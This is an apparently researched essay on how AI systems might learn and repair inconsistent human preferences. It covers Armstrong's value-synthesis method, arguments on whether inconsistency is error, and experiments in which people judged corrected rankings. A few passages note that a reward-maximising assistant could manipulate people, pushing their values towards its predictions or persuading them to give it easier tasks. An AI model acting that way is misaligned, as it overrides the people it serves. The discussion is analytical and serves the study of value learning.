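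2. A short program can turn the policy into a degenerate explanation. For example, it can give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the highest reward.

If c and d are the lengths of these extra pieces of program, then

K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + c + d

The degenerate explanation is therefore never much more complex than the true one, however complicated the person is.

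Simplicity also can't distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite. Any explanation that fits their choices still fits if the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before choosing. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and slips once, can therefore be described as someone who prefers C to B and B to A, tries to get the worst option, and slips once.

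These proofs assume a programming language in which such steps are short. Choosing a language in which the sensible explanation is written as "0" and all the others are extremely long would require already knowing which explanation is sensible. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, would exclude the three pure degenerate explanations, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another elsewhere.

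Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main argument is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of someone's behaviour would have to specify the size of every such effect. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, and people's judgments of that vary across cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked.

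Critics of the conjecture have replied that the brain presumably does produce behaviour by applying some planner to some set of wants. So the shortest program for the behaviour might contain the sensible explanation, and a search for simple programs would find it. This may be right, but it would only make the sensible explanation about as simple as the degenerate ones. Simplicity still wouldn't favour the sensible explanation over its opposite, because the two are about equally simple whether or not the conjecture holds.

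### Assumptions that could help

People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must be using more than observed behaviour and simplicity to decide. They also rely on beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions.

The usual assumption is noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the possibility that someone always aims for the worst option, but it fails when people repeatedly make the same mistake. A smoker who always chooses the cigarette may be making such a mistake.

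Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume resource rationality, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Mistakes are then more likely when a good decision takes a lot of thought, and an observer should give more weight to choices made after longer deliberation. Suppose the designer had timed the answers about C and A, and found that 8 of the 11 answers for C were very quick, compared with 2 of the 9 for A. Among the slower answers, A beats C by 7 to 3, so the cycle disappears if the other two majorities stay the same. But the quick answers might instead reflect a strong feeling that needed no deliberation. Mindermann and Armstrong also doubt that researchers can apply the idea in practice, and argue that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

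Another possible way to tell a mistake from a real preference is to look at how someone reaches a decision. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house of kings and tens. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two opposite preferences could explain why. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

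If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variable names mean what they appear to mean, and a human brain has no labelled variables. In practice, people would watch Alice in other games, but interpreting those games also requires normative assumptions.

Better predictions of behaviour wouldn't remove the need for such assumptions. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong distinguishes between attributing preferences to people to predict their behaviour and doing so to satisfy them. A model that predicted all 60 schedule answers would still be compatible with every row of the table above.

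### Armstrong's weights and endorsements

Armstrong's 2018 blog post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, sets out a method for combining a person's conflicting values. The method openly makes many normative assumptions. It uses the person's opinions about their own values, or second-order preferences, to decide how much each value should count.

A value, in this method, is any statement the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" or "I want to keep slim". An AI estimates two things about each one:

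- Its weight, w(v), is how strongly the person holds it, from 0 to about 100.
- Its endorsement, θ(v, x), is how far it approves or disapproves of x, from −1 to 1. Here x can be a reward, such as being slim, or another value.

Each reward then counts in proportion to the total weight of the values that endorse it:

weight of R = Σ w(v) θ(v, R)

Disapproving of a reward differs from wanting its opposite. Suppose "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 40, and "I'm not worried about my weight" expresses full disapproval of the reward for slimness, with a weight of 50. Adding these would give slimness a weight of −10, as if the person wanted to be fat. They don't, so Armstrong lets disapproval reduce a reward's weight only to zero.

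Armstrong's method can treat the schedule verdicts as values, weighted by their margins of 10, 4 and 2 answers. If each verdict fully endorses a reward of 1 for the schedule it favours and −1 for the other, A scores 10 − 2 = 8, B scores 4 − 10 = −6, and C scores 2 − 4 = −2. The ranking is A-C-B, and the scores are proportional to HodgeRank's. With only first-order preferences, Armstrong's weighted sum is therefore equivalent to least squares.

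Armstrong's main way of detecting mistakes is to predict how people's values would change. For example, someone may want to be slim only because they expect it to make them happier. If they would stop caring about slimness once they were slim but no happier, the AI should give slimness a low weight and happiness a high one. Similarly, the designer could try to predict whether the worker would still want schedule C after a month of working it.

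The same approach covers questions that people haven't considered, but here the AI could influence the answer. Someone with no opinion on liposuction might oppose it after reading "lazy people can cheat by...", or support it after reading "efficient people can optimise by...". Armstrong therefore averages only over futures in which people think about the question without undue influence from the AI. How to define those futures is still an open question, and Armstrong regards it as critical.

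### Averaging over orderings

Second-order preferences can refer to one another. If value F disapproves of value P, and P disapproves of F, the weight of each depends on the weight of the other. Armstrong's solution is to put the values in some order and adjust them one at a time, using only the values that come before:

W(vₖ) = max(0, w(vₖ) + Σ θ(vⱼ, vₖ) W(vⱼ)), summed over all j < k

The method repeats this for every possible ordering and averages the results, so that no ordering has a special status.

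Suppose a worker gives a weight of 60 to value F, "I want my evenings free for my family", and a weight of 40 to value P, "I want to earn more".

| How the values regard each other | F first | P first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each endorses the other at 0.5 | F 60, P 70 | F 80, P 40 | F 70, P 55 |
| Neither refers to the other | F 60, P 40 | F 60, P 40 | F 60, P 40 |
| Each rejects the other at −0.5 | F 60, P 10 | F 40, P 40 | F 50, P 25 |
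| Each rejects the other at −1 | F 60, P 0 | F 20, P 40 | F 40, P 20 |
| F rejects P at −0.5, P endorses F at 0.5 | F 60, P 10 | F 80, P 40 | F 70, P 25 |

When each value fully rejects the other, the result of using a single ordering depends on an arbitrary choice of which value comes first. Starting with F (free evenings) eliminates P (the wish to earn more), while starting with P makes P twice as important as F. Averaging the two results keeps both values and gives F twice the weight of P.

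No value with a positive weight can disappear completely, whereas consolidation deletes some of the person's statements. Each of n values comes first in 1/n of the orderings, where nothing reduces it, so it keeps at least 1/n of its original weight. This guarantee is weak when there are many values, because with a hundred values, one might keep only 1% of its weight.

A reader suggested instead adjusting all the values at once, repeatedly, using the weights from the previous round. With this method, the weights don't always settle. For example, two values that each have a weight of 50 and fully reject each other would both alternate between 0 and 50 forever. Averaging over orderings gives each a weight of 25.

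But averaging can also weaken second-order preferences for no good reason. Suppose the person with the schedules prefers A to B because A starts ten minutes later, and prefers C to A because C leaves time for a sick parent. They also think family should count for more than ten minutes of sleep. This second-order preference has a weight of 8, and it fully endorses "C over A" and fully rejects "A over B".

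| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second-order preference | 10 | 4 | 2 | A-C-B |
| Average over all orderings | 6 | 4 | 6 | C-A-B |
| Second-order preference always first | 2 | 4 | 10 | C-B-A |

The second-order preference comes before any given verdict in only half of the orderings, so averaging halves its effect. Applying it first would be more natural, since nothing in this example refers back to it. Armstrong later proposed doing this wherever preferences fall into clear levels, each referring only to those below it. Circular cases still need another method.

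### An adequate synthesis

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong aims for an adequate synthesis of a person's values rather than an elegant one. An adequate synthesis doesn't lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values. It also gives any strong value or second-order preference a strong influence on the result, unless the person's other values point strongly the other way. Armstrong thinks philosophers have often sought elegance by ignoring most of what people value. Hedonic utilitarianism, for instance, counts only pleasure and pain.

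A method that keeps nearly everything will also keep some mistakes. In *The low cost of human preference incoherence* (2019), Armstrong argues that keeping a mistake matters less than losing a real preference, comparing quirks in human preferences to one-off market regulations. If a government caps the price of bread and does nothing else, bakers will make smaller loaves and more cake. Customers lose a little, but the market mostly adjusts. A capable AI could work around quirks in the same way. If people fear terrorism far more than the risk warrants, the AI could make them feel safe with as little effort as possible and put most of its effort into larger dangers.

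The schedule data give some support for this view, because in them keeping a mistake doesn't change the ranking, while deleting a real preference changes the person's first choice. If "C over A" is a mistake, A scores 8 when the designer keeps it with a weight of 2 and 10 when the designer deletes it, but the ranking is A-C-B either way. Now suppose the verdict is about a sick parent, and the person holds the second-order preference about family. Averaging over orderings then puts C first if the designer keeps the verdict, and A first if the designer deletes it.

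Armstrong calls the comparison with markets a "weak analogy", and readers raised good reasons for caution. One pointed out that an AI that can work around biases can also work around real preferences. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows which is which, so the AI would have no reason to spare the real ones. Another reader described someone who wants something sweet but mistakenly asks for a cucumber. Respecting this mistake would leave them with no sweet food. Armstrong replied that quirks are usually more like wanting sweet food except between two and three in the afternoon. Respecting a mistake therefore loses the person little if it affects only a few choices, but they could lose much more if it affects their whole idea of how to get what they want.

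A low weight also doesn't limit a quirk's influence if its reward can grow indefinitely. An AI maximising the weighted sum of rewards might then devote almost all its effort to the quirk. Putting every reward on the same scale would prevent this, but different ways of doing so can lead to different results.

### Difficulties with the method

Armstrong's formula sets every value's endorsement of itself to zero, and averaging handles values that refer to one another. Neither step covers values about the synthesis as a whole. For example, some people would much prefer an entirely utilitarian moral theory to one that is 99.99% utilitarian. A weighted sum will almost always include a little of something else, which is what they wanted to avoid.

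People may also want the AI's account of their values to match the values they end up with. Suppose the AI predicts that a person will end up giving some value a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and therefore uses the average, 5. The person will disagree with the AI in either case. If they have told the AI that they want its account to match their values, it has a reason to push their weight towards 5. Armstrong notes that people might find this objectionable.

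Another difficulty is that many people don't like being told what they want. If an AI announced that it had computed their values, they would insist on different ones. Armstrong suggests ignoring the objection if they would reject every answer equally, and otherwise choosing an answer they would reject less strongly. Ignoring it seems too quick, because someone who objects to having a machine settle their values may care about who decides, and no answer from the machine would address that concern. The designer could instead have the software only point out the conflict and leave the repair to the person.

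Many details of the method are also arbitrary. When a reader asked why it separates weights from endorsements, Armstrong explained the distinction but said that "not all the options I chose have deep philosophical justifications". People's own second-order preferences are supposed to justify these choices, and Armstrong even lets them change the method itself. But those preferences have to be combined too, and the default method is the starting point for doing so. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong works through a simple case and suspects there may be a cleaner way to combine preferences.

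A reader of another Armstrong post, *A theory of human values*, worried that the method could lock in people's values too early. Most people haven't thought carefully about how to resolve conflicts between their values, so their second-order preferences may be no more reliable than the ones they are meant to correct. The reader would worry less if the AI used the method on a philosopher such as William MacAskill.

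The method may also find values that don't exist. One reader imagined a man called John, who chooses at random between sleeping, collecting flowers and killing cats. Armstrong conceded that an AI would have to interpret John using assumptions about ordinary people, and so would attribute human values to him. Something similar could happen with the schedule data. Someone who answered all 60 questions by flipping a coin would produce a cycle of majorities about one time in seven, and the weighted sum would still return a ranking.

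### The case for treating inconsistency as error

Armstrong's reluctance to delete anything makes less sense if most inconsistencies are mistakes. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, made the usual inconsistent choices when he first saw the Allais gambles. He then redescribed the gambles as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets and noticed that, within each pair, 89 tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took. He changed one of his choices and said he had corrected an error.

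General arguments also support this view. EJT notes that many writers think money pumps show that rationality requires consistent preferences. If so, the person has a reason to give up their cycle that doesn't depend on anyone else's values. People also agree about many mistakes. In a comment on his 2018 post, Armstrong writes that almost everyone considers anchoring (the effect seen with the social security numbers) a bias and thinks people are less rational when drunk.

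On this view, the designer should treat the schedule cycle as the result of errors and estimate the ranking behind it. As before, the estimate depends on what kind of errors the person makes. If the Bradley-Terry model with the fitted scores were correct, a cyclic remainder at least as large as the one in the data would occur only about 4% of the time. That is some evidence against the model, and so against its ranking, A-C-B. But suppose the person ranks the schedules A-B-C and finds A and C so hard to compare that they practically guess. There would then be about a 41% chance of their choosing C over A at least 11 times in 20, so the cycle could easily be due to error.

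Even a convincing argument that someone has made a mistake may not show which choice was wrong. Savage could also have become consistent by changing his other choice. Mindermann and Armstrong, discussing work by Slovic and Tversky, note that people also disagree about which answers to the Allais problem are rational. The error view is most persuasive when there is separate evidence of a mistake, such as a misread question, and least persuasive when the inconsistency is the only evidence.

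### The inner rational agent

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that correcting people's errors may not reveal any consistent preferences. They were criticising behavioural economists who try to "purify" people's choices by removing the effects of bias and then recommend policies that satisfy the preferences that remain. This approach assumes that every person has inside them a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, and that human psychology is a faulty shell that stops the agent from getting what it wants.

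A cafeteria customer takes cake or fruit, whichever comes first in the display. A purifier would say that the customer has a real preference between the two, and that the display distorts it. Infante and colleagues imagine someone who has the same feelings as the customer, but perfect information, attention and self-control. None of these determines whether that person wants cake or fruit. They could reason without mistakes and still want whichever looks more tempting at that moment, so their preference could still depend on the display.

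Mindermann and Armstrong show that the same behaviour fits many combinations of wants and biases, so an observer needs further assumptions to choose between them. Infante and colleagues' criticism goes further by questioning whether any of those combinations is the true one. Armstrong partly avoids this objection because his method constructs a set of values instead of claiming to discover one. But the method still produces a single reward function, which reflects the setting of a choice only if some of the person's values concern that setting.

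For the schedules, the criticism implies that the designer shouldn't overrule "C over A" just to complete a ranking. The designer should look for a specific mistake, such as the worker misreading the pay for schedule C, then correct the information and ask again. If there is no such mistake, all three verdicts can stand, each applying only to the pair it compared. A worker offered only A and C would get C. If all three schedules are available, the verdicts don't determine an answer, so the worker should choose.

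This is reasonable for a single worker but would be hard to apply to a reward model, which has to score millions of new answers that nobody will choose between. Someone can also correct errors without believing in an inner rational agent. For example, they only need to know what a form said to say that a person misread it.

### Values that don't fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer another reason why there may be no complete ranking to recover. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or beauty. These values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. In one of their examples, a person must choose between staying in a democracy, with a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may have thought clearly about both values and still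 be unable to say which option is better.

One proposal models decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options by each value separately. They then commensurate, or weigh the values against one another, to form preferences where they can, leaving gaps where they can't. Finally, they choose using whatever preferences they have.

Under this model, the schedule cycle could arise without any mistakes if the worker cares about three things and the schedules rank differently on each.

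| Value | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Time with their children | A, B, C |
| Time with a sick parent | C, A, B |
| Pay | B, C, A |

If the worker can't weigh these values and picks whichever schedule does better on two of the three, they will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Deleting "C over A" would overrule the worker's concern for both the parent and the pay, although neither concern was a mistake. It would be better to show the worker this table and ask whether one value should take priority in this decision. Their answer would determine the ranking. If they can't answer, the repair should leave the schedules unranked.

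The designer usually has only the answers, not the reasons. A cautious designer could treat only clear majorities as preferences and the rest as possible gaps. In the schedule data, "A over B", at 15 to 5, is the only verdict that coin flips would rarely produce. Keeping only that verdict would put A above B and leave C unranked.

The designer could test for a gap by adding a bonus to C, like the dollar added to the Fabergé egg. If the worker still wavers after a bonus that would settle other close decisions, they probably have no preference between C and A.

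Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept some repairs that produce a single score. In narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade their values off against one another, and a reward function can represent the result. Problems arise when a system applies such scores more widely. An assistant that values some careers above others, when its user has no preference between them, might steer the user towards a career they never chose. Similarly, an assistant that adds up rewards across many tasks has an incentive to persuade people to give it easier tasks.

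Treating conflicts as gaps has its own risks. A designer could excuse any contradiction by calling the person's values incommensurable, even if the person was just clicking carelessly. A system also sometimes has to act before anyone can fill the gap. If an assistant must assign a schedule today and knows only that the worker prefers A to B, it can rule out B but has no basis for choosing between A and C. It should tell the worker that it chose arbitrarily, and shouldn't record the choice as the worker's preference.

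## Experiments in which people judged the repaired preferences

A designer who can't tell whether an inconsistency is a mistake or a real preference can show people a repaired version of their preferences and ask whether they accept it. This is the most direct test of how far a repair moves from what people would endorse, but only a few experiments have used it. People showed little enthusiasm for corrections that software made, though they often removed contradictions themselves once someone pointed them out.

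### Automatic correction

In *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, Linares (2009) had graduate students compare options two at a time, removed the intransitivities from their answers, and concluded that doing so may not be worth the effort. According to Ishizaka and Antoniades, 18 students compared five compact cars, both overall and on looks alone. An algorithm corrected their answers and produced a new ranking. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* reports that most of the students said in a questionnaire that the new ranking didn't represent their preferences better.

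This is weak evidence, because a majority of 18 can be as few as 10. If every student had answered by flipping a coin, at least 10 would have said "not better" about 41% of the time. "Not better" also includes students who found the two rankings equally good. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction*, say the result shows that correction makes the ranking worse, which is a stronger claim than Linares made.

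Linares suggested repeating the experiment with corrections made by the participants themselves, and Ishizaka and Antoniades did so with 62 people. Each person did two tasks. One was to say how they would prefer to travel from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport: by train, coach, taxi, shared car or their own car. The other was to judge how close five cities are to Portsmouth, which has a correct answer. The procedure was the same for both:

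1. The person compared the five options in pairs, saying how many times better or closer one was than the other.
2. The software calculated an original ranking from these answers. It also calculated an automatic ranking, after correcting the answers by goal programming, an optimisation method.
3. If Saaty's consistency ratio was 10% or more, the software pointed out the most inconsistent answer and invited the person to change it. Anyone who declined saw the next most inconsistent answer, and so on. The revised answers gave an interactive ranking.
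4. The person chose the ranking that best represented their view, without knowing which method had produced which.

People whose first answers passed the 10% test had nothing to correct, which left 39 people in the travel task and 34 in the distance task.

| | Original | Automatic | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel: people who chose this ranking | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Distance: people who chose this ranking | 12 | 4 | 18 |
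| Distance: people for whom it was closest to the truth | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Distance: average error per city | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.045 |

In the travel task, people split almost evenly. But with only 39 people, the share who would choose the automatic ranking in a larger group could plausibly be from 23% to 52%, so a moderate preference for or against it could have gone unnoticed. In the distance task, people clearly avoided the automatic ranking. The other two rankings were chosen by 18 and 12 people, a difference that could easily be chance.

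The third row covers only 31 people. The 2014 paper gives 20, 2 and 9 for the same number of people, so the counts are uncertain, though the original ranking comes first in both sets of counts. People most often chose the interactive ranking even though the original was usually closer to the truth. But the average errors of the two are nearly equal, so the original may often have been only slightly closer.

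### How correction made the distances worse

The scores in the distance task add up to 1, and closer cities get higher ones. Southampton, the closest, should get 0.471, but it averaged 0.423 in the original ranking and only 0.338 in the automatic one. Edinburgh, the farthest, should get 0.022, but it got 0.046 in the original ranking and 0.068 in the automatic one. The original scores were therefore too close together, and automatic correction moved them even closer. It didn't change the average order of the cities, which was correct with all three methods.

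Ishizaka and Antoniades refer to a 2012 note by Gaul and Gastes on why automatic correction fails. In this task, the form may have contributed to the failure. Southampton is about 21 times closer to Portsmouth than Edinburgh is, and London about 12 times closer. If the form used Saaty's usual scale, which stops at 9, even someone who knew every distance would have had to answer 9 for both, making their answers inconsistent. An algorithm that made the other answers fit these two would have changed correct answers to fit the scale's limit.

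In the travel task, Ishizaka and Antoniades report that a clear preference for people's own cars faded in the interactive ranking, where the cars' average score is 0.214, compared with 0.337 in the original ranking. The 0.214 is probably a misprint. The other four interactive scores add up to 0.671, so the cars' score should be 0.329 for a total of 1, which means the preference hardly changed.

This experiment tested only whether it helps to correct people's answers before fitting scores to them. Nobody had to choose between a cycle and a ranking, because the original ranking was already a repair that gives each option one score however inconsistent the answers are. There is a little evidence that people accept the fitted scores, though it comes from a comparison that is easy to win. In a 1997 experiment by Huizingh and Vrolijk, people choosing a room to rent were more satisfied with the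 result of Saaty's method than with a random choice.

### Letting people reconsider

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) left the repair entirely to the participants, 596 students at Cornell University. The students made hypothetical choices between retirement investments, in which each outcome was an amount to spend every year from age 65. The same investments appeared in several formats; for example, one showed a gamble in two stages and another showed only the overall odds. Students were inconsistent if they chose differently in the two formats, or if their choices among several investments formed a cycle.

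The researchers then showed the students the conflicts among their own choices. When two formats had led a student to different choices, they asked whether the situations were different enough to justify choosing differently. The student could change either choice, both or neither. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the researchers said they couldn't work out how to rank the options and invited the student to rank them or tick a box to refuse.

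| Students who attended two sessions (237) | Choices that differed between formats | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Share revised when pointed out | 46.0% | 72.9% |
| Frequency at the start, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 38.1% |
| Frequency at the end of the second session | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Benjamin and colleagues also asked students about pairs of choices that already agreed, to check whether the questions alone made people change their answers. Students made these pairs inconsistent only 1.9% of the time, so people don't change their answers just because someone asks about them. But this check can't rule out that students changed inconsistent choices to look consistent, because students whose choices already agreed could look consistent by changing nothing.

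The 72.9% figure for cycles should be read more cautiously, because there was no similar check for them and any ranking a student gave would remove the cycle. The figure is the share of cycles for which students were willing to rank the options when asked. Before making any choices, the students had read about a game-show winner whose preferences among three prizes formed a cycle, and 54.4% said they could imagine feeling that way.

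When students revised choices that differed between formats, they said in 45.7% of their answers that they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for consistency, but students who gave the second may have either discovered what they had wanted all along or formed a new preference during the experiment. If they formed a new preference, the repaired choice matches what they endorsed afterwards but not what they wanted when they first answered.

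The most common reason students gave for refusing to rank the options in a cycle was that they didn't know what they preferred (45.6% of answers). Other answers were that the options were equally good (15.0%) or too hard to rank (13.8%). Many of the cycles that remained may therefore have reflected gaps in the students' preferences rather than contradictions.

Reconsidering their choices did not make students more likely to follow one rule, which required them to make the same choice at a later stage whether or not they had earlier turned down a safe investment. They broke it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some people may really care about what they gave up. They tested the theory that passing up the safe option makes people more willing to take risks, but where students' choices still differed, they took less risk after passing it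 up about as often as they took more.

Removing contradictions also didn't settle the students' preferences. At the end of the first session they averaged 0.1 cycles each, but when they chose again two to four weeks later, they averaged 0.8. Among those who saw the same amounts of money both times, first choices agreed across the two sessions 72.5% of the time, and reconsidered choices 77.7%. The higher agreement after reconsidering suggests that students weren't just removing conflicts at random, but more than a fifth of their reconsidered choices still differed between sessions.

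People change less when nobody points out the conflict. Benjamin and colleagues describe a study by Breig and Feldman, who gave people 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of them without explanation. On an index where 1 is full consistency with expected utility, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the possible improvement. Participants could revise only some of their choices, so the increase probably understates the effect.

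### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow before showing them any conflict. Participants could have certain choices between gambles made by applying a rule, or choose themselves. Under the transitivity rule, for example, two choices a participant had already made would determine a third. The gambles paid up to $30, and any decision could determine a participant's payment, so people had a reason to accept only the rules they trusted.

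On average, about 85% of participants accepted each of six standard rules, including 83% for transitivity. The participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had selected to provoke violations. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each violation next to the rule they had accepted. They could change their gambles, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict as it was.

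To measure how readily people accept any rule an experimenter offers, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, is the rule that someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick C over A. Only about 10% of participants accepted a given opposite rule. The table shows, for each kind of rule, what people did when their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. "Irrelevant options" is the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B.

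| Rule | Violations | Changed gambles to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Irrelevant options | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Opposite of irrelevant options | 42 | 14% | 43% | 38% | 5% |
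| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |

People who resolved a conflict between their gambles and a standard rule usually changed their gambles to fit the rule. But in a fifth of cases they also changed their gambles to fit an opposite rule, which hardly anyone has a good reason to follow. Some of the revisions towards the standard rules may therefore have come from confusion or a habit of obeying rules. This explanation looks unlikely for transitivity, because nobody changed their gambles to fit a rule that required cycles.

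The evidence is much weaker for independence, the rule that the Allais choices break. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated this part online with 500 people. Participants changed their gambles to fit the independence rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Those with below-average scores on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their gambles to fit independence as to drop the rule. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. Changing a gamble to fit the rule was therefore not a clear sign that a participant had understood it.

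Leaving a conflict in place isn't good evidence of a real preference either. One of the six rules was to take the gamble with the better chance of winning more than any given amount. It was the most popular rule, and it is hard to see why anyone would want the other gamble. Yet people who had accepted this rule and broken it left the conflict in place 49% of the time. Some may not have understood the explanation, and others may have been tired. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to make their own choices instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

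Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (*Reconsidering mistakes*, 2026) reanalysed these data. The original analysis counted every violation separately, which gave more weight to people who broke many rules and to rules with more questions. After correcting for this, Bayle and colleagues found that people were reliably more likely to revise in favour of the standard rule than its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant options.

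They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about irrelevant options. People who had accepted the rule and broken it brought 21% of their violations into line with it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect was in the same direction as in the original laboratory data but smaller, since the same calculation there gives 71% and 17%. Many online participants also seem not to have understood the rules. The standard rule was accepted by 78% and its opposite by 51%, so at least 29% must have accepted both.

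Bayle and colleagues conclude that people who break independence are better understood as rejecting the rule than as making a mistake. But they also suggest that people may not notice when they have broken the more complicated rules, in which case they haven't rejected them. They note another possible reason for the difference between rules. In two of the three sets of gambles that tested transitivity, one gamble was clearly the best, so a violation was probably a lapse of attention that was easy to recognise and correct. People might be less likely to correct a cycle among options that are hard to compare, like the three schedules.

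### Arguments on both sides

Older experiments tried to change people's minds with arguments. In 1968, MacCrimmon had business executives make some choices and read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, then discussed the principles with them for about half an hour. Most of their choices followed the principles either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally steered the executives.

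Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky avoided this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974) by using written arguments. Participants chose between Allais gambles and, in a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, between bets with known and unknown odds. They then read an argument for the choice they had made and one against it. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that few changed their choices. In a second experiment, participants read the arguments before choosing. Benjamin and colleagues call the results puzzling. In both problems, people rated the argument against independence as more convincing, yet most chose in line with independence in the Allais problem. Whether they endorsed independence depends on whether one goes by their ratings or their choices.

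Later work mostly agrees. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, presented Savage's argument to 147 people whose choices had real payoffs. Bayle and colleagues report that violations of the axiom persisted. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Eli taught participants the independence rule, a rule based on Allais's defence of the usual choices, and a third that contradicts both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would have.

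Each of these designs could sway people's judgments. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that testing rules involves some "education" or "preaching", whether the rules are presented in the abstract or people are confronted with them directly. Giving arguments on both sides helps only if they are equally persuasive, which an experimenter cannot independently check.

### Moral judgments that change over time

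If people's answers change from week to week, their opinion of a repair may change too. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied such changes in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), using choices about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants compared two imaginary patients who differed in up to eight ways, such as how long they had been waiting, how many children they had and how many years of life they would gain. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time.

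The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Depending on the comparison, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one. Two answers from the same person to the same question would differ from each other more often than that. The figures exclude people who dropped out early or failed attention checks, whose answers were probably less stable.

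People changed their answers most when the comparison was difficult, for example when four features favoured one patient and four the other. People who considered more features or took longer to decide were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes aren't just random noise. But the link with difficulty doesn't show this, because random errors can also be more common when two options are close in value, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

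Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of real change by fitting a model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but pure noise would produce no trend. The trend doesn't show that people had reconsidered their values, though. Participants with stable answers relied on fewer features over time, and the paper suggests that they may have been working out what mattered most to them or getting tired. An AI should probably learn from their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second, but the choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

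The study therefore gives no figure for how much of the change was noise. It groups people by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. On both measures, 153 people were in the less stable half and 147 were in the more stable half. Because the cut-offs are medians, these counts don't show how common instability is.

The groups do show that models trained on people's answers are less accurate when those answers are less stable. For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, a small language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors overall. In the least stable group, models also became less accurate over time in three of four tests.

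Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone randomly gives an unusual answer to a question 20% of the time, even a perfect model of their values will mispredict their answer 20% of the time. A high error rate therefore shows that the model has drifted from the answers the person gave, but not necessarily from what the person wants.

### Accepting the rule but not the repair

People can endorse consistency and still reject a particular repair, because consistency doesn't determine which preference to give up. Suppose 100 workers all have the schedule cycle and agree that their preferences should be transitive, but 40 would give up C over A, 35 would give up B over C, and 25 would give up A over B. A designer who repairs everyone's preferences to A-B-C gives 60 of them a ranking they would reject, even though all 100 accept the rule the designer followed.

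This would explain much of the difference between the experiments. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants decided for themselves which gamble to change, and Benjamin and colleagues' students supplied their own rankings. In Linares's experiment, an algorithm selected which answers to change. It had no information about which answers the students regarded as mistakes, and it could produce a perfectly consistent ranking by changing answers the students were sure of.

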